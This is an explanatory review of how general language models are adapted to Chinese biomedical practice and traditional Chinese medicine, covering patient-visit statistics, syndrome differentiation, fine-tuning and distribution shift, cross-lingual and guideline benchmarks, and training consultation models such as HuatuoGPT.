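# Adapting general language models to Chinese clinical practice and traditional Chinese medicine

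## Chinese clinical practice, traditional Chinese medicine and model adaptation

A general language model, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, answers questions on any subject. Its medical knowledge comes from whatever medical text its developer collected, most of it in English and much of it written for Western health systems. Adapting such a model to Chinese clinical practice means training it further, or giving it instructions and documents, so that its answers fit the patients, drugs, guidelines and consultations of Chinese hospitals and clinics. Part of this work concerns biomedicine as practised in China, and the rest concerns traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), a system of diagnosis and treatment, chiefly with herbs and acupuncture, that physicians in China practise alongside biomedicine. TCM sorts patients into categories that biomedicine lacks.

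### Where patients go

China's health system recorded 10.65 billion patient visits in 2025, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026). The Commission's Chinese-language note on the same figures, *2025年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报新闻解读稿* (2026), reports that more than half of these visits, 5.65 billion, were to primary care: urban community health centres, rural township health centres and village clinics, and small private clinics.

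国家卫生健康委's *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025) reports that tertiary hospitals, the highest grade, numbered only 4,111 in 2024 and took 28.3% of all visits. The 570,000 village clinics took 1.44 billion visits, or about seven a day each. So a model trained on tertiary hospital records has learned from a minority of Chinese consultations, and probably from the sicker patients.

Patients also consult physicians in writing, on websites and apps. The 2024 bulletin does not count these consultations, but it reports that 68.0% of larger public hospitals offered telemedicine. The consultations matter to model developers because they can collect the questions and answers in bulk. *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one data set of 63,000 items from online consultation sites.

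Xinhua's *AI breathes new life into China's time-honored TCM tradition* (2026) reports that TCM made up 20.3% of medical visits in 2025. TCM institutions and departments counted 1.85 billion visits that year, which is 17.4% of the 10.65 billion total. The 20.3% figure probably excludes village clinics from the total, as the 19.3% share in the Commission's 2024 bulletin does. Yet 92.5% of village clinics offered TCM in 2025, as did 99.9% of community and township health centres, according to *群众就医负担持续减轻 全国医疗卫生机构超110万个* (2026) from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. Of the TCM visits that the Commission counted in 2024, 50.1% were to TCM hospitals, 18.2% to TCM clinics, and 31.7% to TCM departments in other institutions.

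China's health system uses herbal medicines alongside Western drugs, often in the same hospital. 姚 (2025) reported in *2025健康观察* that the 2025 national insurance list covers 1,857 Western drugs and 1,396 Chinese patent medicines, which are factory-made herbal products. In 2024, China had 796 hospitals designed to combine Western and traditional Chinese medicine. A patient with chronic gastritis, a lasting inflammation of the stomach lining, can get an endoscopy and an acid suppressant from one physician and a herbal prescription from another. A model that advises on either prescription needs information about both.

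### One consultation, step by step

*Remodeling of Gut Microbiota Metabolic Function Is Associated with the Therapeutic Effects* lists the usual Western drugs for gastritis as prokinetics (which speed the emptying of the stomach), acid suppressants, and agents that protect the stomach lining. A TCM physician can accept the endoscopy report but still needs to identify the patient's syndrome (*zheng*), a pattern of symptoms and signs that determines the treatment. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with gastritis, which may present as liver-qi stagnation, spleen deficiency or stomach-yin deficiency, each with its own treatment.

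These names do not translate into biomedical ones. In TCM theory, "liver" and "spleen" refer to functional systems that are only loosely related to the anatomical organs. *Qi* is the energy that should circulate through the body, and *yin* is its cooling, moistening side. Liu and colleagues call liver-qi stagnation a theoretical construct with no direct biomedical equivalent, so a model cannot derive a syndrome from an endoscopy report by translating its terms.

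A physician of traditional Chinese medicine begins with four examinations. Observation covers the complexion and tongue. Listening and smelling, which share one word in Chinese, cover the voice, breathing and any odour. Inquiry means questioning the patient, and pulse-taking assesses the quality and rate of the beat at the wrist. Only inquiry produces text by itself, so a language model receives the other three as a physician's written description unless someone connects it to a camera or a pulse sensor.

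The doctor then infers the syndrome from these findings, a step called syndrome differentiation (*bianzheng*). *Associations of Interleukin-1β with H. pylori-Induced Gastric Atrophy and Syndrome of Dampness-Heat* lists the criteria two expert TCM doctors used to classify patients with stomach disease. Distending pain in the upper abdomen and under the ribs, frequent sighing, symptoms that vary with mood and a "string-like" pulse indicate liver-stomach disharmony, which is closely related to liver-qi stagnation. Poor appetite, fatigue, bloating after meals, loose stools, a pale tongue with tooth-marked edges and a weak, thin pulse indicate spleen-qi deficiency.

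Real patients can have several syndrome patterns at once. *Exploratory Factor Analysis for Validating Traditional Chinese Syndrome Patterns* covered patients at four hospitals with chronic atrophic gastritis, in which the glands of the stomach lining waste away. The analysis grouped their findings into six patterns. Five of these each appeared in 76.7% to 84.2% of patients and the sixth in 42.5%, so the average patient had more than four patterns, and the physician had to judge which was the main one. Sources also differ on the list of possible syndromes, so someone has to choose a list before a model's answer can be marked right or wrong. Liu and colleagues name three syndromes for gastritis, the factor analysis found six, and a 2009 Chinese consensus document on atrophic gastritis has eight.

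The physician derives a treatment principle from the syndrome, such as moving the stagnant *qi* or fortifying the spleen, and then derives a formula from the principle. *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the traditional name of the whole chain, *li-fa-fang-yao* (mechanism, method, formula, herbs). Many formulas are old. *Treatment of Chronic Gastritis with Traditional Chinese Medicine* traces Banxia Xiexin decoction, which physicians use for gastritis with a mixed cold-heat syndrome, to a treatise of the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220 CE. The decoction has seven herbs, including pinellia, coptis, ginger and ginseng. Each herb in a formula has a role. The sovereign herb acts on the main problem, ministers reinforce its effect, assistants treat secondary symptoms or temper harsh effects, and a courier directs or harmonises the other herbs. The physician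 then adds or drops herbs for the individual patient, sets each dose in grams, and checks the result against the traditional lists of herbs not to combine.

In a clinical trial reported in *Chinese herbal compound prescriptions combined with Chinese medicine powder*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) enrolled 216 patients with the same biomedical diagnosis, atrophic gastritis with erosions. Patients in the herbal groups received one of eight formulas, depending on their syndrome. Three of the formulas correspond to the three syndromes above.

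| Syndrome | Herbs in the formula | Some herbs that the other two formulas lack |
|---|---|---|
| Liver-qi stagnation | 12 | Bupleurum root 9 g, cyperus rhizome 12 g, chuanxiong 9 g |
| Spleen deficiency with qi stagnation | 11 | Astragalus root 18 g, codonopsis root 15 g, poria 18 g |
| Stomach-yin deficiency | 14 | Glehnia root 15 g, ophiopogon tuber 15 g, lily bulb 30 g |

Only bitter orange, amomum fruit and liquorice appear in all three formulas. A model that identifies the right disease but the wrong syndrome will therefore get most of the prescription wrong, at least by a TCM physician's standards.

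The trial provides little evidence on whether the patient would be worse off. After four weeks, the herbal groups and a control group on an aluminium-magnesium antacid did not differ significantly in erosions or tissue pathology, the two primary endpoints. The herbal groups reported better symptom scores, but the patients were taking visibly different medicines, which can sway reported symptoms more easily than endoscopy findings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the herbs were superior overall, which is more than the primary endpoints support. No group took herbs chosen for the wrong syndrome, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect depended on syndrome differentiation.

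At follow-up, the physician asks what has improved, what persists and what is new, and adjusts the formula accordingly, a practice called *sui zheng jia jian*. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the physician removes gypsum (*shi gao*) because the patient's heat signs have gone and adds atractylodes (*bai zhu*) because the spleen deficiency remains. The right second prescription therefore depends on the first one and on the patient's response to it, and a model that processes each visit separately has no access to either.

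### How developers adapt a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining. The developer cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

as small as possible, where w_t is the token at position t. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that in fact came next. It contains no term for truth or for place. If most sentences about gastritis in the training text go on to acid suppressants, then acid suppressants become the likely continuation, and a herbal formula becomes likely only where the preceding words resemble the Chinese texts that contain one.

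Continued pretraining repeats the original pretraining task on text from a new domain. Li and colleagues describe a TCM corpus of 3.4 billion tokens drawn from university textbooks, the publications of different TCM schools and research articles. Such text teaches the model vocabulary and theory, but not how to respond as a physician would when someone describes a stomach ache.

Developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. Chen and colleagues used 40,000 outpatient records, with the symptoms as the prompt and the prescription as the answer. The pairs can also be exam questions with their answers, or whole dialogues. When a stronger model writes the answers, the method is called distillation. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write out the reasoning from symptoms to prescription for another 16,530 cases, then trained smaller models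 on the result.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a physician, another model, or a program that checks for forbidden herb pairs. In retrieval, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, a search system finds relevant documents at the time of the question, such as a current guideline, and adds them to the prompt with the patient's details. A hospital can replace a guideline in its document store in an afternoon, but a model trained on the old one may keep reproducing it.

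Fine-tuning on clinical records uses what a physician wrote as the target output. The loss depends on how closely the model matches that text, whether or not the patient improved.

### Distribution shift

Let x be what the model receives (symptoms, tongue, pulse, history) and y the right answer (a disease, a syndrome, a prescription). The training cases follow some joint distribution P_train(x, y), and the cases that the model meets in use follow another, P_use(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between the two:

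P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

It can arise in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes only the inputs change. Suppose a developer tunes a model on hospital records, in which physicians describe the tongue coating and pulse in standard terms, and then offers it to the public online. A patient types that her stomach feels stuffed and she has been in a bad mood. A physician would judge this message the same way in either setting, so P(y | x) is unchanged, but P(x) has shifted toward inputs that were rare in the training data. The natural remedy is to add training cases written in patients' own words.

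The frequency of diseases can change instead, while each disease looks the same as before: P(y) moves and P(x | y) does not. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that 60% of patients with atrophic gastritis report a certain group of symptoms, and 20% of other stomach patients do. In a specialist department where 40% of patients have atrophic gastritis, a patient with those symptoms has it with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. In a village clinic where 5% have it, the same calculation gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or 14%. A model tuned in the department would overdiagnose badly in the village. Here a correction exists that needs no retraining, provided that someone knows both sets of frequencies:

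P_use(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_use(y) / P_train(y)

The formula requires a model that outputs sound probabilities for each disease, and these are hard to get from a chatbot that writes a paragraph of advice.

The hardest case is when the same input has a different right answer in the new setting. Take a patient with an eroded stomach lining and no *H. pylori*, the bacterium behind much gastritis. In a gastroenterology department, the right answer is an antacid or an acid suppressant, which a 2017 Chinese consensus recommends for erosions, as Zhang and colleagues note. In a TCM department, it is a formula that depends on the syndrome. The rule linking input to answer differs between the departments, for reasons unrelated to how common each disease is, so the developer cannot learn the second department's rule by collecting more records from the first. The developer needs answers from the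 new setting, or has to write the setting into the input ("this is a TCM clinic that follows the 2009 consensus") and train on cases from both, so that otherwise identical inputs can be told apart.

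## Why models trained mainly on English text make errors in Chinese medicine

A model trained mainly on English text can get a Chinese medical question wrong for at least four reasons. It may misread the Chinese. It may lack a fact specific to China, such as how common a cancer is there. It may follow an American guideline when the hospital or examiner follows a Chinese one. The question may also depend on a TCM concept, such as a syndrome, that English medical text hardly covers.

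Errors from reading Chinese badly and errors from not knowing Chinese clinical practice need different remedies. A hospital can put the Chinese guideline into the prompt, which may fix a guideline error but will do little for a model that reads Chinese badly. Researchers can partly separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. A change in score points to language if they only translated the question and the correct answer stayed the same, and to local practice if they kept the language and changed the country.

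### Reading Chinese

Developers choose a model's tokens by counting which strings are common in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "stomach" will probably get its own token, while a rare Chinese character may be split into the two or three bytes that encode it. Each byte means nothing alone, so the model has to learn the character from the combination, with few examples. Herb names and old medical books contain many rare characters, so tokenisation could plausibly cause errors in traditional Chinese medicine. Its share of the errors is unknown, because models with different tokens also differ in training data. Comparing a model's scores on the same questions before and after translation gives a rough upper limit on tokenisation's effect in ordinary medical Chinese, because the difference includes every difficulty with reading.

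*HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. The team had 1,000 English medical test items translated into eight other languages, including Chinese, and had two bilingual medical experts check each translation. Each item has the same correct answer in every language, so Chinese guidelines and disease rates do not affect the results. Across 14 models, accuracy on the multiple-choice and logical-inference items was 6.5 points lower in Chinese than in English.

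Individual models varied widely around that average. On the four multiple-choice sets, which have 300 questions in each language, GPT-5.4 averaged 86.7% in English and 85.3% in Chinese, a difference of four questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.0 points lower in Chinese, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points lower, and Llama 3.3, an open model from the American company Meta, scored 10.7 points lower. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher in Chinese. The translations may account for some of the loss. Experts rated the machine-translated Chinese the least fluent of the eight languages, and on one data set their corrections raised the models' Chinese accuracy by 3.4 points, more than GPT-5.4's entire drop.

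Between August and October 2024, Yao, Duan and colleagues tested seven models on the 600 questions of China's 2023 national medical licensing exam (*Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, 2025). Baichuan, a Chinese model, came first with 86.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came second with 83.8%. Four more Chinese models scored between 69.0% and 80.8%. Llama 3 scored 48.0%, below the pass mark of 60%. When the researchers translated the questions from Chinese into English, GPT-4o's score fell to 81.0%, so the Chinese wording had not lowered its score. They suspect that the translation introduced errors.

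Unlike the other six models, Llama 3 did worse on simple recall than on clinical cases, which Yao and colleagues take as a sign that it had trouble with the Chinese. The exam format may also have been a problem, since Llama 3's accuracy improved markedly when the prompt included three worked examples. To check whether the models had already seen the exam in training, three physicians wrote 100 new questions in the same style. Llama 3 reached 74% on these. GPT-4o scored 84% and Baichuan 87%, both almost exactly as before, though with only 100 questions the three-point gap between them could easily be chance.

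GPT-4, an older model, had more trouble with the language. In *Evaluation of large language models under different training background*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2024) gave 600 questions from the same 2023 exam to GPT-4, which scored 65.2%. Four medical students read the models' explanations of their answers. The researchers attributed 20.1% of GPT-4's errors to misunderstanding the question or prompt, compared with 2.1% for ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. That is about 42 of GPT-4's 209 errors, so most had some other cause. If GPT-4 had answered all 42 correctly, it would have scored about 72%.

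The effect of classical Chinese, the terse written language of the old TCM treatises, is harder to judge. *Lingdan-V2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick out medical terms from classical texts and from modern clinical records. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about the same on both (62.1 and 60.8 out of 100), so the old language need not be an obstacle. But DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and a model trained on little classical text may well do worse.

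### Local facts and guidelines in a radiation oncology exam

If the strongest models read Chinese nearly as well as English, their remaining errors should come mostly from faults in their medical knowledge. A Chinese research group tested this in radiation oncology. Chinese practice in this field differs from American practice because cancers of the nasopharynx (the upper throat) and squamous oesophageal cancer are far more common in China, and because the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology writes its own guidelines. These differ from the American ones in the order of treatments and in which drugs are available.

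In November 2025 the group gave four models 562 mock questions for the national exam that radiation oncology residents take to become attending physicians. They turned off web browsing, asked each question once in a new session, and told the models to follow Chinese practice and national guidelines. A senior radiation oncologist then translated the questions into English, a second one checked the translation, and the group repeated the test in English.

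| Model | Developer | Correct in Chinese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | Alibaba (China) | 86.3% (485) | 83.3% (468) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 85.2% (479) | 80.8% (454) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google DeepMind (UK/US) | 82.6% (464) | 82.2% (462) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 75.1% (422) | 76.2% (428) |

One board-certified radiation oncologist answered the same questions and got 81.3%. With a single physician, this is no more than a rough marker.

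GPT-5 answered six more questions correctly when they were translated into English, a difference well within chance (P = 0.655). Chinese clinical notes are full of English fragments, such as the tumour stage "cT4N2M0" or the drug combination "R-CHOP". The Chinese exam questions also contain such fragments, while the translated ones are entirely in English. Neither Western model did noticeably better on the translation, so if the mixed language confused them, it lowered their scores only slightly.

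GPT-5 gave 140 wrong answers to the Chinese questions, and two senior radiation oncologists sorted 76 of them by cause. In 33 cases, they judged that GPT-5 had followed an international guideline or general protocol that differs from the Chinese standard. They attributed another 16 to Western statistics and the remaining 27 to errors of fact or logic. One of the 16 questions involving Western statistics asked what share of all cancers arise in the head and neck. GPT-5 gave the American Cancer Society's figure of under 5%, but the answer key has 5–10% because these cancers are more common in China.

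The group's example of a guideline error is less convincing. It concerns radiotherapy after surgery for seminoma, a cancer of the testicle. The answer key gives a dose of 20–30 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation), the standard preventive dose in China for stage I disease, in which the cancer has not spread. GPT-5 answered 40–45 Gy, which is at least a third more radiation than the key allows and could be more than twice as much (45 Gy instead of 20).

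The researchers attributed this error to differences between guidelines, but they also say the higher dose comes from protocols for high-risk patients or for salvage treatment, which is given after an earlier treatment has failed. The doses therefore differ because the patients differ, which has little to do with the country. American and European guidelines also recommend about 20 Gy when a patient with stage I seminoma has radiotherapy, so GPT-5's dose would have been wrong there too. If more of the 33 cases are like this one, the researchers have overstated the role of differences between guidelines.

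The researchers conclude that GPT-5 reasoned soundly and mainly lacked local knowledge, but their evidence leaves considerable doubt. They could not classify 64 of the 140 errors, because GPT-5 gave no explanation or an ambiguous one. Of the 76 errors they did classify, 49 (64%) had a local cause. The share among all 140 could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the unclassified errors had a local cause, to 81%, if all of them did. The researchers also did not classify the other three models' errors, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-5's deficit of 63 questions these errors explain. Qwen, for example, may also have answered some questions by international guidelines.

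Gemini's results are a bigger problem for this argument. Gemini also comes from a Western developer, yet it answered only 15 fewer questions correctly than DeepSeek and 42 more than GPT-5. GPT-5 scored lower on recall (71.4%) than on clinical reasoning (81.0%), which is consistent with a lack of local knowledge, but Gemini scored higher on recall (84.4%) than on clinical reasoning (79.6%). The gap between the average scores of the two Chinese models (85.8%) and the two Western models (78.8%) is therefore largely due to GPT-5's low score. Something else about GPT-5, or the settings of its web interface, may have affected that score as much as the language of its training text.

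The models may also have seen the questions during training. These were publicly available practice questions, which a Chinese developer is more likely to have collected than an American one. The researchers found no direct matches online, but they could not inspect any model's training data. DeepSeek scored 4.5 points lower when the questions were translated (P = 0.013), which would be expected if it had partly memorised the Chinese wording, but also if it had learned its oncology in Chinese.

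The results make it fairly safe to say that language was not GPT-5's main problem on this exam. Missing local knowledge was probably a substantial problem, but the results do not show how large it was.

### The same patient under two guidelines

A cleaner test of the guideline explanation would place the same patient in two countries while keeping the language the same. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google ran such a test, though not for China, in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians that has a US edition and an International edition, which also draws on British, European and other guidelines. Where the editions disagreed, they wrote a patient case with two sets of correct actions, one per edition, and told the model which region the patient was in. This gave 731 pairs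 of cases, all in English.

Seven Gemini models, the newest of which was Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed the US recommendations in about 69% of cases and the International ones in about 58%, a gap of 11.1 points, even though the models had information about the region. Some answers used British vocabulary, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but applied criteria more typical of American practice. A clinician who judges by the wording could easily mistake such an answer for one based on local practice.

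When the researchers added the matching guideline to the prompt, the score on International cases rose by 18.9 points to 77.0%, and the gap between the regions fell to 5.4 points. Web search helped less, adding 4.2 points. Adding the wrong region's guideline lowered the scores below their starting level. This is good evidence that a large part of the deficit comes from which guideline the model has, since the reading and most of the medicine stayed the same. It also means that a hospital search system that returns an American document for a Chinese patient can do more harm than no search at all. One weakness of the experiment is that a Gemini model also graded the answers. It agreed with physicians' ratings on 89% of a sample of 200, but the researchers had tuned the grader on that same sample.

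The result may not apply equally to China. Most British guidelines are in English and on the open web, so a model could easily have learned them. Chinese guidelines are mostly in Chinese, so the bias towards American practice is presumably stronger there.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) included guidelines from mainland China in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They wrote a conversation between a clinician and a patient around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, and tested eight models released up to August 2025. In one task, the model had to continue the conversation at the point where the clinician should apply the recommendation. GPT-5 did so correctly in 63.2% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 50.0%. In another task, the model had to name the guideline behind the advice. GPT-5 did better than the DeepSeek and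 Qwen models on guidelines from most regions, but not on those from mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese developers have trained their models more thoroughly on Chinese guidelines.

GPT-5 seems better at applying guidelines in general but less familiar with the Chinese ones. Canada, Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia supplied 88% of the recommendations, so the overall scores are weak evidence of performance on Chinese guidelines.

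Guidelines can differ between countries even when doctors have access to the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. Doctors in the United States estimate a patient's risk of fracture from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, age and sex. A patient who falls just short of treatment under one tool might qualify under the other without either doctor making a mistake.

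A low score on a Chinese test does not always mean that a model gives bad medical advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for medical models, checks whether a model uses Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then those written mainly for other populations. A model that gives sound advice based on American guidelines fails this check unless it explains why it used a lower-priority source. The rule is sensible where disease rates, available drugs or insurance cover differ. But it measures agreement with Chinese practice, and only a comparison of patient outcomes could show whether patients would do worse on the American advice.

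### TCM concepts without an English equivalent

A model trained mainly on English text has learned the basic terms in a cancer guideline, such as "tumour" and "dose", but it may lack those needed for a question about traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). In English medical text, "liver" is nearly always followed by words about the organ, such as "enzymes", "cirrhosis" or "transplant". A model trained on that text is therefore likely to produce those words, which are useless for a question about liver-*qi* stagnation. It is hard to say how much harm translation itself does, because the main exam comparisons put their questions in Chinese, but they do show that performance depends heavily on the training text.

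*TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 multiple-choice questions from TCM licensing exams and practice papers and tested 29 open models, all small enough for a user to run locally. Alibaba's Qwen2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 60.8%, while Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion, scored only 39.6%, even though larger models usually do better. No version of OLMo, an American family of open models, scored above 27%. Guessing among the five options would get about 20% on the questions with one right answer. A Qwen2.5 model about the same size as the largest OLMo had the best score, 78.0%.

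Poor reading of Chinese probably doesn't explain Gemma's score. On the translated biomedical questions in HealMed, a larger Gemma 3 model averaged 62.0% in Chinese and 67.3% in English. The comparison is loose because both the model and the questions are different, but a five-point drop on ordinary medicine does not suggest that Gemma models cannot read Chinese. Huang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the Qwen models were trained on far more Chinese text.

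That text may have included the exam questions themselves. Three licensed TCM practitioners each answered 4,801 questions, and all three got the same 616 wrong. The best model on this set, a Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, answered 87.3% of those 616 correctly, about the same as its 86.7% on the whole set. A model that worked out its answers from TCM theory would probably have made more errors on the questions all three practitioners missed, so the similar scores look more like recall of textbooks or exam papers. The models' lead over the practitioners was also largest on questions about regulations and smallest on diagnosis and syndrome differentiation, where recall helps least.

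GPT-5 is much larger than any of these models and has learned a good deal of TCM. Hua and colleagues tested it on questions from the LingLan benchmark written in the style of the TCM licensing exam. GPT-5 answered 87.6% correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 95.5%. On a subset of hard questions, the scores were 52.3% and 81.0%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong 2.8 times as often as DeepSeek on the full set and 2.5 times as often on the hard one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.1% and 14.5%. The scores of these two models from one American company differ more than those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek, so the developer's country alone is again a poor guide to performance.

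The ranking changed when the models had to write prescriptions. Hua and colleagues scored these by herb F1, which measures the overlap between the model's herbs and those in a reference prescription on a scale from 0 to 100. On the hard cases, GPT-5 scored 20.1, the highest of the models they had not trained themselves, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 17.7. GPT-5 also led this group on a measure that combines the choice of herbs with their doses. But for the herbs that matched the reference, its doses were slightly further off than DeepSeek-V3.1's.

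GPT-5's lead is too small to read much into. If the model and the physician each choose ten herbs, an F1 of 20 means that they have two in common, and GPT-5's advantage over DeepSeek amounts to about a quarter of a herb. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the model with the better exam score is the better prescriber. Having read the standard textbooks helps a model on a TCM theory exam, but matching one physician's prescription also depends on that physician's habits, which no textbook contains. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) extends the comparison of general models to real clinical cases.

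### How far the gap has narrowed since 2023

OpenAI's models improved quickly on the national licensing exam. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 65.2% on the 2023 exam in the test by Zhang, Chu and colleagues, and GPT-4o scored 83.8% in the test by Yao and colleagues. The two groups used different prompts, so the rise of nearly 19 points is approximate. Baidu's ERNIE Bot improved by about as much, from 61.7% to 80.8%. GPT-4 was 3.5 points ahead of it in the first test, and GPT-4o was 3.0 points ahead in the second. There was never a general gap to close between American and Chinese models on this exam, only a small one of 17 questions out of 600 between GPT-4o and the best Chinese model, Baichuan.

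The results in *47B Mixture-of-Experts Beats 671B Dense Models on Chinese Medical Examinations* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) do not fit with the others. The study tested 27 models on 2,800 questions from seven specialties. Mixtral-8x7B, an older and much smaller model from the French company Mistral, came first with 74.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 came second with 64.1%. If these results were right, they would undermine most of the argument about Chinese training text.

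The way Tseng and colleagues ran their test gives reasons to doubt that DeepSeek-R1 is ten points worse than Mixtral on Chinese internal medicine. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but they told every model to reply with a single letter, capped the output at 2,048 tokens, and counted a reply as wrong if their program found no valid letter in it. A model that was still reasoning at the cap would have been marked wrong even if it knew the answer. The paper's title also calls the 671-billion-parameter models dense, although DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, like Mixtral. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, which allowed 8,192 tokens, the same DeepSeek-R1 got 95.0% on TCM licensing questions. The subject is different, but a model with so much Chinese exam knowledge should not trail Mixtral by that much.

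Newer models have improved most at reading Chinese. Misunderstanding accounted for a fifth of GPT-4's errors, while GPT-5.4 loses 1.3 points when the same questions appear in Chinese. The tendency to follow American guidelines has lasted longer. Bergamaschi and colleagues found it in all seven Gemini models, including those from late 2026, although including the right guideline in the prompt largely removed it in most of the larger ones. GPT-5, from 2025, is the most recent OpenAI model with a published comparison on Chinese specialist and TCM exams. It scored 11 points below the best Chinese model in radiation oncology and 8 points below in TCM. Later OpenAI models may have narrowed these gaps.

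Small open models, which matter to anyone who wants to keep patient data on a local computer, have made less progress. The best Gemma 4 model that Huang and colleagues tested scored 44.7% on their TCM questions, five points more than the best Gemma 3 model. A Qwen3.5 model with less than a third as many parameters as the Gemma 4 model scored 50.8%.

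## Training a model to hold a Chinese medical consultation

The exam questions on which GPT-5 and DeepSeek do well contain everything needed for the answer, including the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and usually a list of options. A consultation starts with much less. On a Chinese consultation site, the first message may be only "stomach's been bad for days, what should I take?" The model has to ask for the rest, choosing the few questions that a patient will put up with. It also has to recognise when it knows enough to advise and when the patient should go to a hospital.

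After t questions, the model has only the history

h_t = (m, q_1, a_1, …, q_t, a_t)

where m is the patient's first message, and each q and a is a question and its answer. The model then either asks another question or stops and gives advice. An exam tests only the advice, with the history already complete. In a consultation the model's own questions determine most of the history, so a model that knows its medicine can still advise badly because it never asked for the fact that mattered.

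In an invented case, a woman of 58 sends the message above. The model asks where and when it hurts, and she says it burns in the upper belly, mostly when she is hungry. When asked whether she has had this before, she mentions gastritis two years ago. The model suggests an acid suppressant for two weeks, small meals, and a visit to a gastroenterologist if the pain persists. This is reasonable advice for gastritis, but the model did not ask whether her stools had changed colour. She would have said they had been black and sticky since yesterday, which can mean a bleeding ulcer, and the right advice would have been to go to an emergency department at once. The model would also have needed to ask whether she was taking iron tablets or bismuth, an ingredient of some stomach medicines, since both turn stools black too.

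Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, measured how much the questions a model asks affect the diagnosis. Three models each questioned the same simulated patients for up to five rounds, and five models then made diagnoses from the transcripts. The best diagnostician, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right in 50.0% of cases after five rounds of questions from GPT-4o-mini, but in 43.9% after five rounds from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini was the weakest diagnostician of the five, so asking well and diagnosing well seem to be partly separate skills. Models tended to do worse when they used their questions on details of symptoms the patient had already mentioned, which left fewer for other symptoms and past illnesses. The cases came from American exam questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about Chinese patients, but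 the two skills are probably partly separate in Chinese consultations too.

### Learning from doctors' replies and from ChatGPT's

In 2023, developers tried to teach models to hold medical consultations by training them on written examples. These came from doctors and ChatGPT, and the two sources had nearly opposite faults.

*HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares how ChatGPT and a doctor responded to a patient who wrote "I have a stomachache". ChatGPT listed remedies (rest, warmth, antacids, a doctor if it gets worse) and asked nothing. The doctor asked where the pain was, how bad it was, how long it had lasted, whether the patient had vomited, and what the patient had eaten. The patient had eaten crayfish, and the doctor suspected acute gastroenteritis. Although the example was chosen to show a doctor's strengths, the doctor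 then mistakenly blamed snail noodles, which the patient had never mentioned.

The team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130,288 items from ChatGPT and 95,754 from doctors. Only 25,986 items, or 11% of the total, were real conversations with several exchanges. A language model had polished these because the originals were often too short and colloquial. In most of ChatGPT's conversations, one copy of ChatGPT played the doctor and another played the patient.

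To see what each source contributed, the team trained a model on each one alone. The model trained on doctors' replies asked clarifying questions, but its answers were brief and poorly organised. The one trained on ChatGPT's replies gave detailed, well-organised suggestions but avoided giving a diagnosis, which made it more like a helpful friend than a doctor. The model trained on both asked no clarifying questions until after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had mostly picked up ChatGPT's habits. The team drew these conclusions by comparing replies to the same questions, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the differences were.

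In that last stage, ChatGPT scored sampled replies for informativeness, coherence and accuracy, with the real doctor's diagnosis as a guide. The team trained a reward model to predict such scores and then adjusted HuatuoGPT to increase

r = r_RM − 0.05 × D_KL(π ‖ π_0)

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's replies become less like those it gave before this stage. This penalty discourages odd text that happens to score well.

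Physicians compared HuatuoGPT with ChatGPT in 50 consultations in which ChatGPT played the patient. They preferred HuatuoGPT in 29 (58%) and ChatGPT in 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On single questions, they preferred GPT-4 to HuatuoGPT 89.5% of the time.

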